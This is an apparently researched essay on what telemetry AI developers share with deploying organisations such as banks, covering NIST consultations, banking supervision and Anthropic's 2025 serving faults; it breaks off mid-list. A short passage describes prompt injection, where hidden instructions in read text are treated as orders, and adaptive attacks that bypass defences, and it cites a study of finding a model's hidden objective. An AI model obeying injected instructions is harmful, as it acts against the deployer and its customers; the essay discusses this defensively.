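# Telemetry from AI Developers to the Organisations That Deploy Their Models

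## Who sees what when an organisation uses a hosted AI model

Most organisations that use a large language model do not run it. Their software sends text over a network to a model on another company's servers and receives an answer. The company that trained the model is the developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The organisation that uses the model in its own work or products is the deployer. Often a third party, the cloud host, serves the model to the deployer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out other companies' models from their own data centres, and what they serve can differ from what the developer serves under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what nine developers and seven hosts disclose about the models they run, found that Microsoft switches on a content filter that OpenAI's own interface does not apply.

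The terminology is not settled. European law uses "provider" for the developer of a model, but some people use it for the deployer, according to an industry guide quoted in *Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

Telemetry is data that a running system records about its own operation and sends to someone elsewhere. Deployers already collect plenty of it themselves. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), commercial monitoring tools such as LangSmith and Datadog capture traces (the linked record of the steps in one task), token counts, response times, evaluation results and, in some set-ups, the prompts and answers themselves. Documentation, by contrast, is written by the developer once per model or version. It includes system cards, which report a model's test results and known limits, the disclosures that *The 2025 Foundation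 Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores, and the documents that European law requires of model developers.

Documentation alone may not show a deployer which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the programming interface (API) offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card does not specify which dated version received the scores, so a deployer cannot match those scores to its own logs.

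### One request, step by step

A bank might run its customer-service agent on a hosted model. (An agent is a program that lets a model choose and trigger actions as well as write text.) A customer types that she does not recognise a card payment. The bank's software looks up her account, adds the bank's standing instructions and a page of its fraud policy, and sends the bundle to the model's developer. The bank can log all of this, but the developer receives only the finished bundle and cannot see how the bank put it together. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents back to the accounts behind them, similarly states that the developer observes the calls that cross its interface but not the agent's tools, preprocessing or outside actions.

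The bundle goes through the input checks, where a safety classifier (a separate model or set of rules) looks for signs of misuse and can pass, flag or block it. Suppose the customer has pasted in the text of a scam message and the classifier mistakenly labels it an attack. The bank sees the result, but how much it learns about the cause depends on the developer. OpenAI, for example, can return moderation results for both input and output to its customers if they request them. The bank doesn't see the version or threshold of the developer's own classifiers, or any flag the developer files against its account, unless the developer chooses to share them.

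The developer's systems next route the request to a model version and a group of servers. The bank gets back a model name, which is only the developer's assertion. The name may also be an alias, a label that the developer re-points to newer versions over time. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently stands for, and none reports the route in its responses. Abraham and Bucknall also found no public way to confirm which weights, hidden instructions and classifier settings were live. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, so it would not reflect a private arrangement between a developer and a large bank.

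Before answering, many current models produce a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which they work through the problem. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its interface, lists field by field what a customer can get. The bank can request the reasoning in encrypted form, which it cannot read but can send back on the next turn so that OpenAI does not have to store the conversation. It can also request a summary of the reasoning. Finally, it can request log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer and to the most likely alternatives. Unless the bank asks for these numbers, they stay on the server.

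The draft answer goes through output checks, and each party knows much the same about these as about the input checks. OpenAI marks a refusal by the model as a separate type of output and includes an explanation, so the bank can at least count refusals.

In this case the model requests a tool call to freeze the card before answering the customer. The bank's own code carries out the request, so the bank sees the action, the result and the time. The developer sees the request its model wrote and whatever the bank sends back, but it cannot see whether anyone actually froze the card. For tools that run on the developer's side, such as web search or a sandbox for running code, the developer sees the tool run, and the bank must ask for the search sources or the code's output if it wants them in its records. Requests from OpenAI's tool for operating a computer screen also carry a list of "pending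 safety checks", with room for a code and a message, so a warning can reach the deployer together with the proposed action.

The bank ends up with a log of its steps and the developer with a log of its own, but neither has a record that joins the two. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) says such a record would need a tag on every response identifying the exact weights, prompt template, document index, guardrail settings and decoding parameters behind it. In this example, the bank knows its own prompt template and document index, but only the developer knows the exact weights. In the paper's judgement, no mainstream serving software attaches such tags. A big developer may have in-house tools that come close, but public evidence does not settle whether any does.

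The logging that cloud hosts sell for models and agents may not fill this gap. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google each monitor mainly their own company's systems, and none cryptographically seals the content of an individual model call, so a bank could not later prove that nobody had altered the record. *NovaFabric* presents a competing design, so its criticisms may be biased, but they are specific enough for a customer to check.

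Limited visibility matters because faults can arise between components that each work as intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, a model writes a crisis response, and the episode ends with a formal report. Each party sees only the component it manages, so nobody is well placed to notice how a passing complaint led to that report.

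*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls rigorous audit logging infeasible when a deployer has only black-box access, and urges cloud companies to offer controlled visibility into their systems. "Infeasible" seems too strong, given how much the bank in this example can log. However, the bank has trouble identifying causes. If the agent starts disclosing its confidential instructions, the bank's log will show that it happened but probably not why.

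### What could flow to the deployer

Tracing the request identifies five kinds of information that the developer holds in whole or in part. A sixth kind comes from what the developer learns by observing its other customers.

| Information | What reaches the deployer now | What the deployer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and serving configuration | A model name, sometimes dated; no record of the route | Rerun its own tests after each change; match a published safety evaluation to the model in service; tie an incident to a configuration |
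| Token probabilities | From OpenAI, on request, for the answer text | Send shaky answers to a person; compare the same prompts week by week to detect a changed model |
| Reasoning | From OpenAI, an encrypted copy; a setting for summaries | Check an agent's stated grounds before it acts; reconstruct a mistake afterwards |
| Filter decisions | Refusals; from OpenAI, moderation results on request | Tell a block from a fault; measure how often filters stop honest customers; notice a user who is attacking the agent |
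| Agent activity | Its own tools in full; the developer's tools in part | Enforce permissions; halt a task midway; audit what the agent touched |
| Warnings drawn from other customers' traffic | Little, on the public evidence | Close a hole before an attack seen elsewhere arrives; add real attacks to its test set |

Some of the possibilities in the right-hand column are more doubtful than others. A model can give high probability to a false statement, so token probabilities are at best a rough guide to which answers need checking. Serving configuration looks like the easiest item to supply. Together AI, a host, already publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model (lower precision saves memory and can alter the output). Another host, Replicate, identifies every deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files, so a customer can later confirm that it is still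 using the model it tested.

Warnings are the only item that a deployer could not produce for itself even with perfect logs. Developers that keep their models behind an interface monitor for abuse, but *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found little evidence that they share even summaries of what they find. A developer might learn that a certain phrase hijacks a retailer's agent, and a bank might discover days later, through its own losses, that the same phrase works on its agent.

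### What NIST heard from practitioners

The bank is invented, but people who monitor AI systems for a living describe similar blind spots. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects their accounts. It was written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, which published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The team started with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 attendees, run with NIST's AI Consortium. These headcounts add up to 216, though the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250. In all, the team reviewed 87 papers and heard from about 200 experts outside government. Two reviewers coded the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted extracts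 from the papers under the same themes.

Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: are the results of good quality, and can people understand the system?
- security: can attackers exploit or misuse it?
- compliance: does it keep to laws, standards and rules?
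- large-scale impacts: does it promote "human flourishing"?

A deployer can do much of the human-factors monitoring alone because it handles the conversations with its customers. Functionality is harder to monitor alone. When a bank's accuracy figures drop, the cause may be new kinds of customer question, an outdated policy document or a change to the model, and the bank can inspect only the first two. Operational and security monitoring are limited in the same way.

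Rao and colleagues record two gaps in visibility. The first is a lack of direct sight into model properties, including data use, components, reasoning and the surrounding context. They cite an experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The second gap is an "immature information sharing ecosystem". A workshop participant asked how measurements should be shared "up and down the value chain", and when anyone should report in either direction. The report offers no agreed answer and leaves open who should do the monitoring. It also notes that logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, which makes even one company's records hard to assemble.

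This evidence is broad but rather thin on deployers in particular. The quotations come from notes, not recordings, and the speakers are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether a complaint came from a bank or a professor. At the large workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, with more than one answer allowed. The replies to the request for comment on agent security that CAISI published in the Federal Register (2026) are a better source on what deployers want.

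### The opposite flow

Most earlier writing on monitoring after release covers information that travels the other way, from deployers up to developers and on to regulators and the public. NTIA described both directions in 2024, noting that deployers may lack what they need to use a system properly and that developers may not know where their systems end up. But Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, are more typical. They want to know, and want regulators to know, who uses AI, how, and with what harm. Pratt and Tanjaya likewise concentrate on usage figures, research on social impact, incident reports and user feedback. As a small working example of this upward flow, OpenAI's interface lets deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, preferably a hash (a scrambled code) of the user's name or email address, so that OpenAI can detect someone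 who breaks its rules without learning who that is.

The two flows face different obstacles. Usage data contains what the bank's customers typed, which the bank may have no right to pass on. Pratt and Tanjaya name privacy rules, contracts and competition among the reasons it isn't shared. Totals, such as the share of use by sector or country, are often enough for the recipient. Telemetry for the deployer is mostly about the developer's system. Privacy is a smaller worry for the bank's own requests, because the bank already has its customers' words. The developer worries instead about exposing trade secrets, helping rivals copy the model and showing attackers where the filters fail. Totals are also much less useful to the bank, which needs to know about a particular request, preferably before any money moves. Warnings drawn from the traffic of the developer's other customers belong to both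 flows, because one customer's usage data becomes another's telemetry, and they raise the same privacy problem as other usage data.

### When the deployer runs the model itself

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, change most of this. A bank that runs one on its own machines can fingerprint the file, fix the precision, store every token probability, read the whole reasoning trace and log each decision of any filters it installs. The developer sees nothing of this use, may not know that the bank uses the model, and cannot recall a faulty version. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

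The training data may still be undisclosed, and the bank has to build and staff its own safety checks. Many deployers also rent open-weight models from a host, which brings back part of the original problem. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a stated low-precision format, while Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision it uses. Neumann and Singh make the general point that the software around an open model can be as opaque as a closed model. A bank that runs its model alone also can't receive warnings based on other customers' traffic, because no single company is watching that traffic.

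## What banks and other deployers asked for in 2026

CAISI followed its workshops on monitoring with a public consultation on agents. On 8 January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, in which it asked developers, deployers and security researchers 24 lettered questions, with replies due by 9 March. The request covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as to a bank account or a server, but not chatbots that only talk. Its subject is security, so a reply about an agent's declining accuracy would have been somewhat off topic.

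Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies. Their survey for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, summarises the main positions and lists which questions each filer addressed.

### Question 3(c)

Question 3(c) asks what "documentation or data from upstream developers" might help "downstream providers of AI agent systems" to assess, anticipate and manage security risks in agents already in use. Upstream means towards the company that trained the model. A bank that builds its own agent on a hosted model is a downstream provider. A bank that buys a finished agent from a software company is one step further downstream, and the question does not mention it. "Documentation or data" could include live telemetry as well as written documents, but respondents did not have to say which they wanted.

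NIST then asks whether the useful information differs between open and closed models. For a bank it clearly does, because a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines mainly needs information it cannot get from the downloaded file, such as the training data and the attacks that succeeded in the developer's own tests. If the model is hosted, the bank needs all of this and information about the running service.

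Another follow-up question is which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. If a developer published the exact score at which its safety classifier blocks a message, an attacker could reword a malicious request until it scored just below that threshold. A list of attacks that still work would be even more dangerous, while the date of a model update would help an attacker very little. The risk also depends on the recipient, since a threshold that would be harmful to publish may be fairly safe to share with a bank's security team. The last follow-up question is therefore how the parties could keep such disclosures secure between them.

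The consultation was poorly suited to settling the point about vulnerabilities. NIST warned that it would post every relevant comment without redaction, so banks and developers had little reason to describe an unfixed weakness or a confidential contract. Question 3(c) was also not among the nine that NIST suggested respondents answer first if they were short of time.

### Who answered

The best-known developers mostly answered questions other than 3(c). In Wallsten and Oh Lam's list, OpenAI's reply covers all nine priority questions and three more, but not 3(c). Anthropic's reply covers none of the questions on assessing security, the group that includes 3(c), and Google's deals mainly with threats and security practices. OpenAI's selection follows NIST's priorities almost exactly, so it would be unfair to call this evasion. Amazon and Microsoft addressed the assessment group as a whole,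 so their replies may touch on 3(c). The open-model host Hugging Face, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and the advocacy group AI Policy Network all list 3(c) by name.

The list is only a rough guide to content. It places the joint reply of the American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large banks, under every group except the one containing 3(c), even though the two associations' main proposal answers 3(c) quite directly. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, filed its own reply across all five groups, but Wallsten and Oh Lam do not single out any of its proposals.

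Anthropic made one request that bears on what deployers are told. Together with Microsoft, it argued that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The definitions come from FISMA, the law on federal agencies' information security, and from NIST's guide to handling incidents. If the bank's agent uses its own valid credentials to freeze the wrong thousand cards, nobody has broken in, so a contract that obliges a supplier to report "unauthorised access" might produce no report. A better definition would determine when a warning is due, though it would not supply documentation or live data.

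### The bankers' "nutrition label"

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) describes the proposal as a "risk-scaled" profile for controlled sharing. Like a food label, the profile would give a standard set of basic facts, which a bank could read during due diligence (the checks it makes before relying on a supplier). It would add more information for riskier or more complex uses. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, the label would describe an agent's purpose, the data it depends on and its safeguards, without exposing sensitive details.

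This is a request for documentation. A label could show a bank that an agent relies on an outside model and that a filter checks its output, but it would not show that the developer had since replaced the model unless someone updated the label at each change.

The associations' second proposal came closer to a request for live data. They asked CAISI to publish non-binding practice guides and reference architectures (worked examples of a secure design) for automated dealings between institutions. According to their letter, as quoted by FindKnowDo, the guides would help institutions determine "which automated system is acting, what it is authorized to ..." and what records exist if something goes wrong. The guides would also cover monitoring and rapid shutdown for higher-risk actions. The proposal concerns agents while they run, but it deals mostly with identity, permission and record-keeping.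 Neither summary of the letter reports a request for token probabilities, reasoning traces or filter decisions.

The proposal may be this modest partly because banks would have to write labels as well as read them. Institutions would share information about their agents, so a bank whose payment agent deals with another bank's agent would have to supply information about its own. That would give it reason to keep the form short and the sensitive parts restricted.

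Among the other filers, Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all called standards for logging and observability underdeveloped. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The Agentic Futures Initiative proposed passing warnings between sectors through the information-sharing centres that industries already run for cyber threats. Of everything in the survey, these two ideas come closest to giving a bank the warnings it cannot produce itself, because they could tell one deployer about an attack on another. A catalogue would be slower than a direct alert from the developer, and it would work only if somebody reported the flaw.

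### The preference for voluntary guidance

Industry was close to unanimous that any guidance should be voluntary and based on risk. Wallsten and Oh Lam name nine trade and policy groups that urged this on NIST, including the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA (2026) argued that agents have too many uses and settings for a single approach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet opposed "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements" and preferred guidelines that define target performance. The bankers also wanted their label to be voluntary. NIST is not a regulator, so it could not have required disclosure anyway.

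The weakness of a voluntary label for deployers is that the developer can decline to fill it in. Large banks can require disclosure in their contracts, but small banks probably can't.

NIST published its own summary of the replies in May 2026 as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The abstract reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. Respondents also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They saw several roles for government, including providing guidance on implementation, helping with information-sharing and promoting standards. The abstract has no separate finding on what developers should pass downstream. "Information-sharing" could mean the bankers' label, a vulnerability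 database or something else, so it is weak evidence of support for telemetry.

### Why banks press the point

Banks are used to checking models they did not build, a practice US supervisors call model-risk management. It includes testing whether a model is conceptually sound, comparing its outputs with what later happens, and monitoring it while it is in use. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor is supposed to do the same, which is hard without information from the vendor.

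Current federal guidance on model risk does not cover hosted language models. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced guidance dating from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers the validation of vendor products but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They announced plans for a separate request for information on banks' use of AI.

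The exclusion was in line with what banks had wanted. PYMNTS reported that BPI had earlier urged the regulators to narrow the 2011 guidance. BPI argued that the guidance suited the deterministic models used in capital and liquidity calculations, which always return the same result for the same input, and that applying it to generative AI caused delays. So banks want more information about the models they use, but they do not want the old validation rules to be the basis for getting it.

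Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine bank examination, largely to gather facts. The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026 (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). Federal agencies adopted "super intelligence" as their term for AI under an executive order, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), so the title is not a claim about capability.

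The framework creates no new duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But it shows what an examiner may ask, and many of those questions are hard to answer without the developer's help. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's analysis, highlights a passage recognising that validating a system once may not be enough when updates or third-party modifications change its behaviour, and another warning of vendor systems whose capabilities change without the bank being able to see it.

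National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that a bank generally remains accountable for the risks of using an AI system even if it outsources the system's development or hosting. This includes "fourth-party" models, which are built into a vendor's product but belong to a company with which the bank has no contract. The 2026 framework did not adopt the division of responsibility that Michael Hsu suggested in June 2024, when he was acting head of the OCC. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he observed that most of the responsibility fell on companies that use AI and offered cloud computing as a model for sharing it, since cloud customers and suppliers divide operation and security work according to the service purchased.

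National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists the vendor issues the framework addresses, including changes to a system's functions, notice of incidents and visibility into agents that the vendor operates. These items and the requests in the bankers' letter show that there are many forms of disclosure between a document and a live feed.

| Information | Where it appears | When it would reach the bank |
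|---|---|---|
| Purpose, data dependencies and safeguards | Bankers' label | Before the bank relies on the agent |
| Further detail for risky or complex uses | Bankers' label, added layer | Before use, under controlled sharing |
| Changes to the model or service | OCC framework | At each change |
| Incidents | OCC framework | When one occurs |
| Records of what an agent did | Bankers' practice guides; OCC framework | After a problem, or continuously |
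| Visibility into vendor-run agents | OCC framework | While the agent works |

A change notice could consist of a version name and a date, and it need not include customer information or reveal how the model works. It would let a bank answer one of the examiners' more awkward questions, which is how the bank knows that the system it is using is the one it tested.

The OCC's framework came eight months after the replies to NIST, so it cannot explain why banks wrote them, though the accountability behind it is older. Regulators are also loosening other rules. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal to replace the 2023 guidance on suppliers, which the agencies now think banks have applied too broadly. The replacement would let banks accept some remaining risk where mitigation is impractical or alternatives are few. A bank choosing among a handful of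 frontier developers could plausibly argue that both conditions hold, which would give it less reason to press for telemetry.

### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Bidun Group's reply focuses on agents that delegate work to other agents. Bidun Group says the Board recognises in its report that an agent may take hundreds of steps and make a mistake at any of them, and that an agent of little importance may still have access to important systems. It objects that the proposed practices do not specify where identity, permissions and oversight should attach when the set of agents keeps changing.

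Suppose the bank's card agent starts one helper to read the customer's messages and another to search past disputes. If the log records every action under the main agent's name, the bank cannot tell which helper misread the evidence. If the helpers run on the developer's servers, only the developer can supply the missing names. But the reply deals with delegation inside one institution, where the bank can fix its own labels, so it is useful on what an activity log should contain but weak evidence of demand for developers' data.

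### Controls outside the model

Much of the NIST docket suggests a different answer to 3(c), that a deployer can secure an agent without knowing much about the model inside it. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of leading developers), Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Such a layer is ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools and carries out only the actions its fixed rules permit, whatever the model outputs.

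The case for this is that defences inside the model perform badly. The threat filers mentioned most was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent will read, and the agent treats them as orders. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the Foundation for American Innovation and CSET cited attacks that adapt to the defences and get past them more than 90 per cent of the time. If that is roughly right, a bank would gain little from a detailed account of how the developer trained its model to refuse, and much more from a rule that the agent can never send money to a new account, because the rule holds even when the attack succeeds.

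Filers described several such limits. Least privilege gives an agent access only to what its task requires. Isolation confines it to a closed environment. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, prefers full virtual machines to containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system. A person must approve consequential actions before the agent takes them, and Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without that approval. The OCC's framework adds rate limits, circuit breakers that stop unusual activity, and kill switches.

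The framework also supports the reasoning behind these limits. In a passage that Legal 500 quotes, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent authorised to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The bank sets the agent's authority itself and needs no telemetry to do so.

I find this argument persuasive for theft, data leaks and forbidden actions, but much weaker when an agent does a permitted thing badly. Suppose a bank lets its agent settle disputed card payments of up to $200. The agent handles 1,000 disputes a day and wrongly refunds 20 of them, at an average of $100. After a model update, it wrongly refunds 60 a day, which costs the bank an extra $4,000 a day. The enforcement layer approves them all because each refund is below the limit and goes to a real customer's account. A cap on the daily total may not help either, since 40 more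 refunds could fall within the normal variation between quiet and busy days. If the agent instead starts rejecting honest customers' claims, a payment limit can't help because no money is paid out.

The bank could discover the decline by checking a sample. If staff review 50 disputes a day, they should expect about one wrong refund a day before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance on any single day. Over a week they should expect 7 and 21, a difference they would probably notice. Defenders of outside controls can therefore argue that such controls work even here, provided that the bank pays for the reviews and can tolerate a week of errors. But the sample would not show whether the model caused the decline. A notice on the day of the update would have prompted staff to rerun their tests and review more cases immediately.

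Human approval does not reliably close the gap. According to National Law Review's summary of the OCC's framework, large volumes of approvals can undermine oversight, and a reviewer needs the information, time and authority to reject an action. A clerk who sees only the proposed refund and an approval button will probably approve a mistaken refund that looks plausible.

Outside controls also depend on where the agent's tools run. The bank can intercept a request to its own card system, but it cannot place its own software inside a sandbox on the developer's servers. For tools that run there, it must trust the developer's limits or turn the tools off. The argument for outside controls therefore applies less as the developer runs more of the agent's work on its own servers.

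### The burden on smaller firms

Whatever NIST recommends will cost small companies proportionally more. ACT, a trade association for app makers, warned NIST not to assume that every company has the capacity of the largest cloud operators. Guidance based on that assumption could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other filer that directly raised the effect on competition. They take the concern seriously but doubt that it is a major problem yet, because the filers work at many layers of the agent business and no layer is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the framework.

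They worry more about how NIST chooses a standard. Several companies are promoting their own schemes for giving agents verifiable identities, and everyone else will have to build to whichever design NIST favours. They also think that calling the standard "voluntary" offers little protection. Courts may treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, federal buyers may write it into contracts, and insurers may ask about it. The voluntary guidance that the trade groups prefer could therefore become binding on their members.

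The burden of telemetry on a deployer depends on what the developer sends. A continuous feed of filter decisions or agent steps is useful only to a deployer with software to store it and staff to read it, and a community bank may have neither. If a standard required every deployer to process such a feed, the bank would pay for data it could not use. A common label is easier for small banks to use, since the developer writes it once and every customer receives the same facts. Without a common form, large banks can negotiate notices and audit rights in private contracts, while small banks accept the standard terms. Small banks are also likely to get AI inside a vendor's product and have no direct contract with the model's developer, so a label or change notice would help them only if the vendor had to pass it on.

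## Unannounced changes and faults in a served model

A bank that sees its agent make more mistakes needs to know whether the model behind it has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some customers worse answers than normal under unchanged model names, and the company's own tests missed the decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, explains what happened in unusual detail for a developer's account of its own servers.

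### Three faults in one month

Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and two cloud hosts, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each needing its own software adjustments. Anthropic aims to give customers equally good answers from all of them, but three unrelated faults prevented this at the same time.

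| Fault | Models affected | Start | End | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Not stated |
| Errors in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not stated |

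The routing fault began while Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens. Its system started sending some short requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests there, and two days later misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Misrouting was rarer on the cloud hosts, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

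These averages understate how badly some people were affected. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. One customer of a bank could therefore get ten poor answers in a row while the next customer got none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

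The second fault was the easiest to see. A misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was much harder to find. The serving software picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Anthropic limits the draw to the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, so that the model rarely writes nonsense. The software therefore has to rank the probabilities, which are spread across many chips. Some of the ranking used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler (the program that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) had converted other steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. The steps could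 therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the top token was sometimes left out of the draw. If a model gives "approved" a probability of 0.7 and "declined" 0.2, excluding "approved" makes "declined" the most likely answer.

Anthropic had seen a version of this problem in December 2024 and put in a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. A deployer that sent a failed prompt again might well have got a good answer and blamed something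 else.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed them

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The routing fault had been running for 30 days when the fix began.

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance figures, and tries it on a small group first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because their scores were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token mid-task may barely change the final score. A test can also catch a routing error only if it is routed the same way as customers' requests, which is presumably why Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately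 connected them with a routine load-balancing change.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They restrict when engineers can read customers' conversations, particularly those that nobody has submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it also kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

A deployer such as a bank could read its own customers' conversations and often knew what the right answer should have been, but it did not know which server had produced each answer. If each response had carried a server label, the bank could have compared the servers itself. I think this is the best argument for telemetry in the episode, because the privacy rule that hampered Anthropic would not have hampered the bank.

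### What customers could see meanwhile

On 29 August, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had shown lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls between 25 and 28 August. The problems had lasted 56.5 hours and ended before Anthropic posted the notice. Anthropic blamed a rollout of its "inference stack", the software that runs the model. IsDown, a service that tracks outages, has a copy of the notice, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025).

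In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. He recalled Anthropic stressing that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The notice did not contradict that promise, since the fault was in the software around the weights.

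Anthropic published a fuller account on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page. The entry gave dates for two of the faults and described the first as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic gave the 16% figure only in its postmortem eight days later. The entry listed the routing fault as resolved, although Anthropic finished rolling out the fix on its own platform only by 16 September. A bank that relaxed its extra checks on the 9th may have done so a week early. The entry listed only Anthropic's own products as affected, so a customer on Bedrock could easily have thought it had nothing to check.

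The dates of a fault are useful to a deployer, but they don't identify which responses were affected. Suppose a bank had sent 100,000 requests to Sonnet 4 while the fault was affecting 0.8% of requests. About 800 of the answers would be suspect. Staff could find and review those 800 if each response carried a label. With only the dates, they would have to review all 100,000, or check a sample and leave most of the bad answers in the files.

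### Later cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. Its report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), described several small faults and no single large one. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection had made the model switch languages mid-answer. Tests also showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed.

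The team changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. So OpenAI can already link an answer to a machine, at least for conversations that users report. It found this link valuable but does not pass it to the customer.

Anthropic published a second postmortem in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

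- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
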